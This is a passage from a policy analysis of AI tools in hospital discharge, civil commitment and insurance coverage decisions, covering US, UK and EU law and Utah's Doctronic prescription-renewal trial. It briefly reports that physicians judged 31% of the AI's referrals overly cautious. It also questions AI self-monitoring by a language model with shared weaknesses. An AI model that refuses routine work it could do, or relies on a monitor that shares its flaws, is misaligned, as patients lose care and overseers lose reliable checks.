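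Some psychiatrists would reply that the narrower criteria also did harm. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes how the United States closed 84% of its state hospital beds between 1970 and 2018 without building enough community care to replace them. It cites an estimate that the closures account for 4% to 7% of the growth in the prison population between 1980 and 2000. New York and California have recently widened their criteria to cover more people who cannot meet their basic needs. But a 2020 California audit found that the main obstacle to care was a shortage of treatment, not the wording of the law. Even if wider criteria are wise, adopting them is up to legislatures, and a judge who commits someone outside the existing criteria has not applied the law.

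An objection may have more effect before detention starts. In *Tensions between policy and practice*, Fistein, Clare and colleagues (2016) recorded seven discussions in the east of England between doctors and the specially approved mental health professional who must agree to a detention. In two, the doctors recommended detention but the other professional disagreed, and the patient was not detained. Seven cases are too few to give a rate, and the presence of a researcher may have affected the discussions. But the person who disagreed came from a different profession and could veto the detention. Judges in Brooks's account also have a veto but seldom use it.

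### Detention that no court reviews

A hospital can also hold someone without starting the process that leads to a review. *Due Process Protections Shall Be Afforded to Individuals Facing Involuntary Civil Commitment* (2021) describes *A.S. v. LincolnHealth*, a case in Maine. On 24 February 2020, police brought a man the court called A.S. to a small hospital in Damariscotta. The hospital kept him in its emergency department for 30 days while it looked for a place in a psychiatric hospital.

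Maine law requires that for an emergency admission, someone applies, a clinician examines the patient and signs a certificate, and a judge reviews and endorses the papers. The hospital may not hold the patient for more than 24 hours after the clinician signs the certificate unless a judge has reviewed the papers. LincolnHealth filled in the forms 16 times but never sent any to a court.

On the 18th day, A.S. asked a court to release him. The hospital argued that it could not seek a judge's approval until it had found him a psychiatric bed, and that his legal protections would begin then. It admitted that no court had endorsed this reading, but said it had worked this way for years without objection. The trial judge accepted that the hospital could restart the clock every 48 hours with a new examination, and refused to release him.

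Maine's highest court ruled against the hospital in 2021, after A.S. had left. Because beds were short, legislators had allowed longer stays in emergency departments, but only after a judge's review, so the shortage did not excuse the hospital from seeking one. The court also found that the trial judge should have applied the higher standard of proof from *Addington*.

The hospital had nowhere to send A.S., whom it thought dangerous, and it does not seem to have held him for profit. But it decided 16 times that its own clinicians' judgement was enough, and this continued until he went to court himself. An AI system that updated his risk score every 48 hours would have made the renewals quicker and the file more impressive, but it would not have led a judge to review his case any sooner.

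Shortages cause similar waits in England. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body's *Mental health crisis care* (2026) reports that people in a mental health crisis can spend long periods in emergency departments because of delayed assessments or a lack of beds. An application for detention has to name the hospital that will admit the patient. Someone waiting for a bed may therefore be unable to leave in practice but have no formal detention for the tribunal to review.

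Patients who agree to stay may also have little choice. In Fistein and colleagues' study, some patients agreed to go into hospital after staff told them they had no alternative. One family doctor called this "a thinly veiled threat". The tribunal cannot discharge these patients because they are legally free to leave. The 2025 Act will give them access to an independent advocate, but this part has no start date either.

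Even when an outside review is compulsory, it can come too late. In England, an independent psychiatrist must approve certain treatments for detained patients. CQC, the regulator that appoints these psychiatrists, reports that they changed or refused about one in five of the treatment plans they assessed in 2024/25. But 1,629 requests for a second opinion lapsed because the hospital had discharged the patient first. Detained Black patients waited an average of 21 days for the assessment, five days longer than white British patients. CQC also received 2,552 complaints about the use of the Mental Health Act that year and formally investigated eight, though many of the others had not yet gone through the hospital's own procedure. It upheld seven of the eight at least in part.

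### What a risk estimate proves

Brooks wants courts to stop accepting psychiatrists' opinions about danger based only on clinical judgement, and to require structured assessments of factors that research has linked to violence. An AI system's estimate could be this kind of evidence. The patient's lawyer would have something definite to challenge, but the judge might defer to the number.

Brooks points out that calling someone dangerous is a statement about probability, yet most state laws do not specify how probable, how soon or how serious the harm must be. Suppose a hospital proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that a patient has a 10% chance of seriously hurting someone in the next six months. The court still has to decide whether 10% is enough. If the software labels everyone above 5% "high risk" and the judge relies on the label, whoever set the threshold has made that decision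 instead of the court.

Research offers no obvious answer to how likely violence must be for a patient to count as "dangerous". In the MacArthur study, about 45% of patients in the high-risk groups were violent within 20 weeks. A court could not commit anyone merely for belonging to those groups if "dangerous" meant "more likely than not to be violent". With a threshold of 5%, it could commit far more people, most of whom would never hurt anyone.

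A tribunal would also need to know which outcome the model predicts before giving its score any weight. England's new test will require a risk of serious harm, and a model trained to predict any assault on a ward, including a push that injures nobody, would overstate that risk.

### When the vendor keeps its method secret

The best-known US ruling on secret scoring methods comes from criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The vendor treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whose sentence included six years in prison, argued that this kept him from checking whether his score was accurate.

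The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind his score, because that information came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings to judges, including that the method was secret, that nobody had yet tested the software on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

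*Loomis* binds only courts in Wisconsin, and only in sentencing. Its reasoning would help a patient less than it helped Loomis. A person can read through the fixed list of answers in a questionnaire, but a hospital's AI system may use thousands of entries from a chart, many written by people the patient never met. Even if every entry is correct, the patient does not know the threshold or what the model was trained to predict. A judge who reads a written warning about the score does not learn from it how much to discount the score. A judge who knows that the method is secret may still rely on the score if there is no other estimate.

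A patient facing commitment could fairly ask for more disclosure than Loomis received, because the patient may never have committed a crime. The patient's lawyer would have a stronger case for seeing the threshold and error rates than for seeing the software's code, because a judge needs those figures to understand the score and they reveal less of the vendor's design.

### A model that predicts the court

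Developers can also train a model on what courts have decided. *A hybrid fuzzy logic–Random Forest model to predict psychiatric treatment order outcomes* (Hudon, 2025) uses 176 judgments from Quebec, where hospitals ask the Superior Court for permission to treat patients who refuse treatment and cannot decide for themselves. The model predicts whether the judge will grant the hospital's request in full or only in part, not whether a patient can safely go home.

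Hudon trained the model on 70% of the cases and tested it on the other 53. It was right about 52 of them, or 98.1%. But the published precision and recall imply that 39 of the 53 had the same outcome, so always guessing that outcome would have been right 74% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the most influential input, the length of treatment the court granted (35.2% of the total importance), is unknown until the judge rules. The second most influential is the length the hospital requested (22.6%). Together, the two numbers often reveal the outcome. If a hospital asks for three years and the court grants two, for example, the request has succeeded only in part. The 98.1% therefore does not show how well the model would predict an undecided case. Hudon's stated limitations include the small sample and possible overfitting, but not this problem.

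Hudon presents the model as an exploratory aid, not a substitute for professional judgement. Even a version without this flaw would need to be used carefully, because it would reproduce what judges do, including any deference to psychiatrists. In Hudon's data, the time requested and the time granted had a correlation of 0.77. In England, a model that predicted "no discharge" for every patient would match the tribunal about 90% of the time without using any information about them. If a hospital told the tribunal that such software supported continued detention, it would be presenting the tribunal's own past decisions as new evidence.

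### Medicare's fast appeal

A Medicare patient can make a quick, independent appeal when an American hospital wants to send her home. A Quality Improvement Organization, a government contractor that checks the quality of care, reviews the decision, and its doctors do not work for the hospital or the insurer. Patients can make a similar appeal when Medicare or a private Medicare Advantage plan is about to stop paying for a nursing facility, but they have less time and less protection from the bill.

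| Step | Leaving hospital | End of payment for a nursing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Soon after admission, and usually again in the two days before discharge | At least two days before payment ends |
| Deadline to appeal | The planned day of discharge, before leaving | Noon on the day before payment ends |
| Decision | About a day after the reviewer receives the records | Usually by the day payment ends in a private plan, or up to two days later in traditional Medicare |
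| Who pays during the review | Medicare or the plan, until noon on the day after the decision | The patient, for any days after the end date, if the appeal fails |

Suppose the 81-year-old woman has moved to a nursing facility, and on Tuesday she receives a notice that payment will end on Thursday. To appeal, she or her daughter must phone the reviewer by noon on Wednesday. The insurer then has to send her a detailed explanation and send the reviewer her records. The reviewer asks for her side, and the insurer must show that its decision was correct. If she loses, she can ask for another review and eventually take the case to a judge, but she may have to pay for her care in the meantime.

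In hospital she could appeal without that risk. If she phoned the reviewer on the planned day of discharge, she would owe only her usual share of the cost until noon on the day after the decision. A frightened patient with little money who does face the risk may give up an appeal she would probably win.

The reviewer mostly works from the records, so an AI-written summary that leaves out the night nurse's note could mislead the reviewer as easily as it could the hospital's own doctor. The standard notices also don't require the insurer to reveal that software predicted the end date, so a patient could win the appeal without anyone learning that the prediction had prompted the denial.

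### How many denials patients appeal

Most patients do not appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, across all types of care, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed. Appeals therefore overturned about 10% of all denials.

The 11.7% rate of appeal is lower than the rate the inspector general found for admissions to skilled nursing facilities, but far above the 0.2% alleged in the Lokken case. In these disputes over advance approval, the insurer decides the first appeal itself. If it upholds its denial, it must send the case to an outside reviewer, so the patient gets an independent decision without having to appeal again.

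The English tribunal discharges about one patient in ten, while insurers reverse at least eight in ten of the denials that patients appeal. This does not mean that psychiatrists are right far more often than insurers. Hospitals in England release many patients before the hearing, which removes the easiest cases, and the tribunal also hears cases that patients did not bring. Only a minority of patients appeal an insurer's denial, and the insurer may not have looked closely at the case before the appeal.

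### What a patient in England can do

A patient in an NHS hospital has no equivalent of the Medicare appeal. If the 81-year-old woman were in England and thought she was going home too soon, she could ask the consultant to reconsider or ask the hospital's Patient Advice and Liaison Service for help, but neither request would oblige the hospital to delay the discharge. Many hospitals also offer a rapid review by a different clinical team under Martha's Rule, but this is for patients whose condition is getting worse, not for stable patients who have nobody at home.

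A patient who objects to her release could make a formal complaint, then take it to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who is independent of the NHS. This usually takes months, and the ombudsman can recommend a remedy but cannot order the hospital to take her back. That would not meet the standard in *X v. United Kingdom* for a detained patient, but Article 5(4) does not apply to someone the hospital wants to release.

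The High Court can review whether a public hospital acted lawfully, but it rarely questions a medical judgement. In April 2020, a London hospital went to the court because a patient refused to leave her bed after its doctors had decided she no longer needed inpatient care. She argued that the care offered in the community was inadequate. The judge ordered her to leave and was unwilling to second-guess how the hospital allocated its beds.

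If DERM discharges a patient from the urgent skin cancer pathway, the patient can ask their family doctor for another referral at any time, but may see no reason to unless the mole changes.

### Review by right and review on request

Detention is subject to review because the law treats the loss of liberty as serious in itself. In Maine, a judge must approve an emergency detention even if the patient says nothing. In England, long-term patients come before the tribunal without applying, but patients detained for a short period must apply. When a hospital discharges someone, nobody outside the hospital reviews the decision unless the patient or a relative objects.

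The difference makes sense because most patients want to go home, and an outside review of every discharge would keep thousands of them waiting in beds that other people need. Mistaken detentions are also harder to discover afterwards than mistaken releases, as the Baxstrom case showed.

But a right to object does little for the patients most at risk if released too early. Someone who is confused, alone or exhausted may not be able to read a notice and phone a stranger by noon the next day. The 81-year-old woman wants to go home, so she may not object even if she is not ready.

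These reviewers also consider one patient at a time. If a model overestimates the risk of patients who live alone, a tribunal might discharge ten of them in separate hearings over a year without noticing the pattern. The hospital could comply with every order and leave the model unchanged. None of the appeals described here gives the reviewer power to examine the software's results for other patients, change its threshold or stop the hospital from using it.

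## What regulators and statutes require

A regulator can restrict or stop an AI system for every patient, while a tribunal can rule only on the case before it. Whether the regulator has that power over a tool that helps decide release depends on how the law classifies the tool. The same software could count as a medical device, a way of deciding insurance coverage or an automated use of personal data, and each classification brings different duties. For the patient, it matters whether the law covers the tool at all, whether a human must make the decision, whether that human must be independent of the operator, and who will hear a complaint.

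### Medical device or decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's chart, and give its recommendations to a health professional. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the vendor must also intend the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

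DERM would fail the first condition because it analyses photographs. A tool could meet all four conditions if it read the 81-year-old woman's chart, listed her as ready to go home and showed her doctor why. It would lose the exemption if it discharged her with no clinician involved. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that software that acts autonomously falls under FDA regulation.

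The last condition concerns the vendor's intent, not how the hospital uses the system. A vendor can design a screen that explains each recommendation, and a hospital can then give its doctors 30 seconds per patient to read it.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. This may not cover a tool that displays only "discharge tomorrow", because release decisions are often close and keeping the patient may be just as reasonable.

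Congress also exempted hospital administrative software, including software that manages admissions or predicts future use of services from past claims. Software that lists patients likely to be discharged, so that the hospital can plan beds, could qualify, even though staff might use the same list to decide whom to send home.

Device law does not require a human to make the decision. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. The FDA is independent of the vendor, but it reviews the product, not individual cases. Patients can report harm to the FDA, but the agency does not settle their disputes with hospitals.

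### Coverage decisions in Medicare and California

Since January 2024, a federal regulation has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In a memo to insurers the following month, the agency that runs Medicare applied this rule to software that predicts length of stay. An insurer may use the prediction, but may not end payment for a nursing facility because of it alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets Medicare's criteria.

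A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. That person can work for the insurer, so the patient gets an independent reviewer only on appeal. The memo restricts the grounds for a denial but does not mention performance targets that reward staff for keeping stays close to the predicted length. This omission matters in the dispute over nH Predict.

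Medicare proposed further safeguards on insurers' use of AI in late 2024, then decided in April 2025 not to adopt them. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain outpatient procedures. A clinician must make each denial, but works for a company that receives a share of the savings. A government can therefore create this kind of conflict of interest itself, although WISeR does not cover release decisions.

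California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. If an insurer uses AI in these reviews, the AI must consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the AI.

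Under California's SB 1120, the reviewer can also be the insurer's employee. A patient the reviewer rules against can ask the state for an independent medical review, and the result binds the insurer. The law covers insurers' decisions but not a hospital's own decision to discharge someone. It also gives little help to people like the Lokken plaintiffs, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

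### Mental health limits in the states

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. The state's licensing department investigates complaints and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The law does not mention decisions to release or detain. A decision to end treatment is arguably therapeutic, but the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, including psychiatrists, so it is unclear how the law applies when a psychiatrist relies on a risk score to keep someone on a locked ward. Other states have focused on chatbots. Utah limits how mental health chatbots may use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence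 Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026, lawmakers in Virginia, where Sentara has most of its hospitals, were still considering how to regulate AI in healthcare, according to the local broadcaster WHRO Public Media. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 covering AI used in important decisions about people, including their access to healthcare. New Virginia laws normally take effect on July 1, so any bill passed in the session that opens in January 2027 would probably not bind hospitals before that summer.

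### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical device software that an outside body must approve, systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential services such as healthcare, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. For private health insurance, the list includes systems that assess risk and set prices, but not those that decide when to stop paying for a patient's stay.

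The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and build in automatic logs. They must also design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and resist automation bias. The operator must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These people can be the operator's own staff, and the Act does not require them to approve each decision.

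The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those products include medical devices, as the National Law Review points out. Until August 2028, a discharge tool that counts as a medical device must therefore meet European device law but not the high-risk duties.

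The amendment also widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hospital may need such data to find out whether its tool's assessments lead to longer stays for one ethnic group than another.

Under the EU AI Act, patients can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for the stand-alone uses on its list. A patient whom an emergency department's AI ranks as non-urgent could ask for an explanation, but not one sent home on the advice of a device outside that list.

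### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, generally bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the person must normally still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Such decisions can normally use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

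A hospital could try to avoid Article 22 by having a doctor sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court considered a similar arrangement in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described the method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

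The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, people in OQ's position might get no explanation of their score, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

By analogy, a vendor's risk estimate could count as the release decision if doctors nearly always follow it. The analogy may not hold, because the case concerned loans, and a doctor usually knows more about a patient than a bank knows about an applicant. If it does hold, a hospital's records of how often and why doctors depart from the estimate would be important legal evidence. The decision would probably fall outside Article 22 if a doctor examined the patient again, but probably not if the doctor approved a list in seconds.

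In a 2025 case about the company Dun & Bradstreet, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data, a right Eric Loomis did not have in Wisconsin. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

The person who intervenes under Article 22 of the GDPR can be the operator's employee. A patient can also complain to a data-protection authority or go to court, both of which are independent of the hospital. But the authority's expertise is in the use of data, not in judging whether an elderly patient can climb the stairs at home.

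### The UK's change of approach

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate more kinds of serious decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use health data, so hospitals gain much less freedom than banks.

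The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". That gives a patient grounds to challenge a decision that someone signed without properly reviewing it, though courts will have to decide what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. DERM's autonomous discharges use health data, so NHS England's request that trusts obtain consent also fits one of the Act's exceptions. A patient can complain to the trust and then to the data-protection regulator.

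The UK medicines regulator set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the commission asked whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep AI safe once it is in use, and how to divide responsibility among vendors, healthcare organisations and clinicians. It planned to make recommendations during 2026. The call for evidence imposed no duties, so for now trusts must follow existing law and the conditions NICE attached to DERM.

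### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah has tested a way to expand an AI system's authority gradually, based on its performance. The trial covers repeat prescriptions, not patient release, but the regulator had to decide when a physician could stop checking every case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the system went live in January 2026.

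A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. Doctronic's AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

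| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients could have meant little more than one case per drug. The office later required 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group could move on. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, the total rises to 2,250. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

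TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They found 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

For 1,000 requests, these rates would mean 720 recommended renewals, of which physicians would question about 65, and 280 referrals, of which they would consider about 87 unnecessary. The trial could therefore count both kinds of error, but it measured them by physicians' opinions rather than patient outcomes.

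A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved 97% of recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Utah's newer trials, in which an AI also diagnoses and starts treatment, require at least 95% agreement before moving on. Doctronic would meet that requirement only if the second physician's approvals counted, because the rate without them was 91%.

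The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which can run its service more cheaply once physicians stop checking every case. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Doctronic's safety plan also uses a language model to evaluate every patient conversation. This amounts to self-review if that model has the same weaknesses as the system it checks.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

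### Who answers for a prescription in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it and that financial motives had overridden patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had no interest in any company's finances and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer about money, but the law requires the AI office both to protect the public and to foster innovation, and those aims can conflict.

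The state has since given the board a working group that discusses proposals before approval. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state also considered requiring access to patients' existing records. The State of Utah later told the board in *Healthcare AI* that it had improved the requirements on records and continuity of care.

Every AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the agreement signed in October 2025, the state promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if that physician had no direct contact with the patient. The AI office still presents the named physician as proof that someone is accountable, and it says in its published answers that licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the state requires companies to carry malpractice insurance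 that covers AI or to self-insure. Complaints go to the AI office, or to the licensing division if they concern a practitioner.

In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the trial, Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and another hoped to add more drugs. Loosening the system would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the earlier results would then be weaker evidence of its safety.

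Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. Its first term ran until October 2026, and it is not clear whether the office, which has to decide on any extension, granted one. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state widened the programme in October by approving three more trials that could eventually run without human review.

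Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), although LaRocco and colleagues report that it has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. A company can therefore operate without FDA clearance for as long as the agency chooses not to act.

A hospital could copy the phases for discharge, but phase two would carry more risk. If a physician finds a mistaken renewal the next morning, someone can phone the patient before much harm is done, but a woman sent home alone might fall during the night. Even 250 reviews without a mistake would leave a possible error rate of up to about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

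### The case for lighter rules

Delay harms patients too. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic said that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. Both figures come from a company selling a solution, and its trial has not been shown to save lives. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment faces a real risk, and a stable patient who waits days for a discharge review is in a similar position.

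Checking every case can also take a lot of physicians' time for little benefit. At Utah's rates, physicians would read about 33 recommended renewals for each one that neither reviewer approved, and most disagreements seem to have involved little risk. Checking a random sample would take far less time. The argument for sampling is strongest for routine, reversible decisions and much weaker when releasing a psychiatric patient could endanger someone.

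A vendor may also have to give several regulators overlapping evidence. In the EU, one discharge tool could fall under medical device law, the AI Act and the GDPR. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties partly because technical standards were not ready, and companies would have struggled to comply with rules whose details were unsettled. In the United States, Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote and so discouraged useful products.

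Some rules that require a human to approve decisions may add delay without adding scrutiny. If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, a law requiring a doctor's signature would have changed nothing for those patients. It might have made matters worse by giving the insurer someone else to blame. A lighter rule could protect patients better if it let software decide simple cases but required the operator to publish independently measured error rates.

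In a survey of 136 American prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, only 23.5% supported autonomous renewal of low-risk drugs, even for patients without complex conditions. Support for new prescriptions was 5% or lower. The survey went out through email lists, so it may not represent the profession. Prescribers also have an interest in keeping the work, but they know how often seemingly routine requests are not routine.

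### How the rules compare

The table leaves out mental health law, which gives detained patients their own route to a court or tribunal.

| Regime | Covers a tool that decides release? | Must a human decide? | Must the reviewer be independent of the operator? | Who hears the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | If autonomous or image-based; many advisory tools are exempt | No | No | FDA takes reports but settles no disputes |
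| Medicare Advantage rules | Only the end of payment | Yes, for denials | Only on appeal | Outside reviewer, then a judge |
| California SB 1120 | Only coverage decisions | Yes, for denials | Only on appeal | State's independent medical review |
| Illinois therapy law | Unclear | Yes, for therapy | No | State licensing department |
| EU AI Act | If high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but a human must be able to override | No | National AI authority |
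| GDPR and SCHUFA | If automated, or possibly if doctors rely heavily on a score | Yes, with exceptions | No | Data-protection authority or court |
| UK 2025 Act | If no human is meaningfully involved | Yes for health data, with exceptions | No | Data-protection regulator or court |
| Utah's Doctronic trial | No, only prescription renewals | In phase one | No | State AI office or licensing division |

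None of these regimes requires the first person who checks the AI to be independent of the operator. Independent review comes later, if the patient complains, and only complaints about coverage reliably reach an outside medical reviewer.

These rules protect patients least in an ordinary US hospital discharge. Medicare's coverage rules require someone to reassess the 81-year-old woman if an insurer's software suggests that she no longer needs care. Those rules do not apply if the hospital's software suggests the same thing to a hurried doctor, and the tool may also be exempt from device law. She can still use Medicare's fast appeal, but she may never learn that software was involved.

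LaRocco and colleagues also identify a gap in the records that regulators request. Device rules focus on a system's average performance when it goes on sale, and do not require it to record how confident it was in each later decision or why. A vendor could satisfy the FDA with excellent average performance and still be unable to explain why its system sent a particular patient home.

The American coverage rules require a human to be involved when an insurer refuses care but not when it approves more, so they don't protect patients from being kept too long. If a hospital that is paid by the day used an AI system to justify another week on a psychiatric ward, and the insurer's software approved the payment, neither Medicare's rules nor SB 1120 would require a clinician to ask whether the patient could go home.

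## What a hospital would need to be answerable

A patient who goes home too soon, or stays in hospital for no good reason, because of an AI system's assessment may want to know who is responsible. A California court considered an early version of this question in the 1980s, in a case where the pressure on the doctor came from a payer's discharge date rather than software.

### The doctor who accepted the payer's date

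In January 1977 Lois Wickline had part of a blocked artery replaced at a hospital in Van Nuys, California. She needed two more operations within a week. Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people with low incomes, had agreed to pay for ten days in hospital. Her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, asked for eight more days because he feared an infection or another clot.

*Wickline v. State of California* (California Court of Appeal, 1986) describes how a Medi-Cal nurse handled the request. She could approve all eight days but not refuse them, so she phoned whichever of the programme's doctors was free. He was a general surgeon, and he authorised four of the days before he had seen the form. The danger was in the circulation to the patient's leg, but he later explained that he had assumed her temperature, diet and bowels were normal because nobody had mentioned problems with them.

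Polonsky could have phoned Medi-Cal to ask for more time, but he did not, partly because he believed Medi-Cal could tell him when a patient had to leave. Wickline protested but went home on January 21. She came back nine days later with a clot and an infection, and Polonsky had to amputate her right leg. He testified that she would have kept it if she had stayed the full eight days, though another of her doctors disagreed.

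A jury awarded Wickline $500,000 in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Rule on Claim That State Forced Amputation*. The appeal court overturned the award, ruling that the decision to discharge belongs to the treating doctor, and that a doctor who gives in to a payer's limit against his own medical judgement "cannot avoid his ultimate responsibility for his patient's care". A payer can also be liable, for example if it arbitrarily ignores a doctor's appeal, but none of Wickline's doctors had appealed. Every doctor who testified agreed that the discharge had met the standards of the time, so she would have found it hard to win against Polonsky too.

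The California Court of Appeal was less protective of payers in *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California* (1990) than in its earlier ruling. A psychiatric patient had killed himself after his insurer stopped paying for his stay. The court let the claim against the insurer go ahead and rejected the idea that the treating doctor is always solely responsible for a discharge.

Neither case involved AI, and courts outside California need not follow them. But by the same reasoning, a doctor who thinks a patient should stay but signs the discharge because software lists the patient as ready could not put all the blame on the software. The reasoning in *Wickline* also gives a hospital or insurer an incentive to discourage objections, because it is safest from a lawsuit when its doctors never object.

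### Whom clinicians would blame

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers who should answer for an AI system's mistake. They were 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants, most from one university hospital system. They read four scenarios in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. The scenarios differed in whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and in whether it acted without telling anyone or passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with it and recorded why. The prescribers then rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

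On average, respondents gave organisations more responsibility than individuals in all four scenarios. The statistical evidence for this was weakest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had agreed with it. Respondents gave clinicians slightly more responsibility in that scenario than when the AI had reported high confidence (by 0.16 points). They gave patients the least in every scenario, even though they knew the patients had consented to the use of AI.

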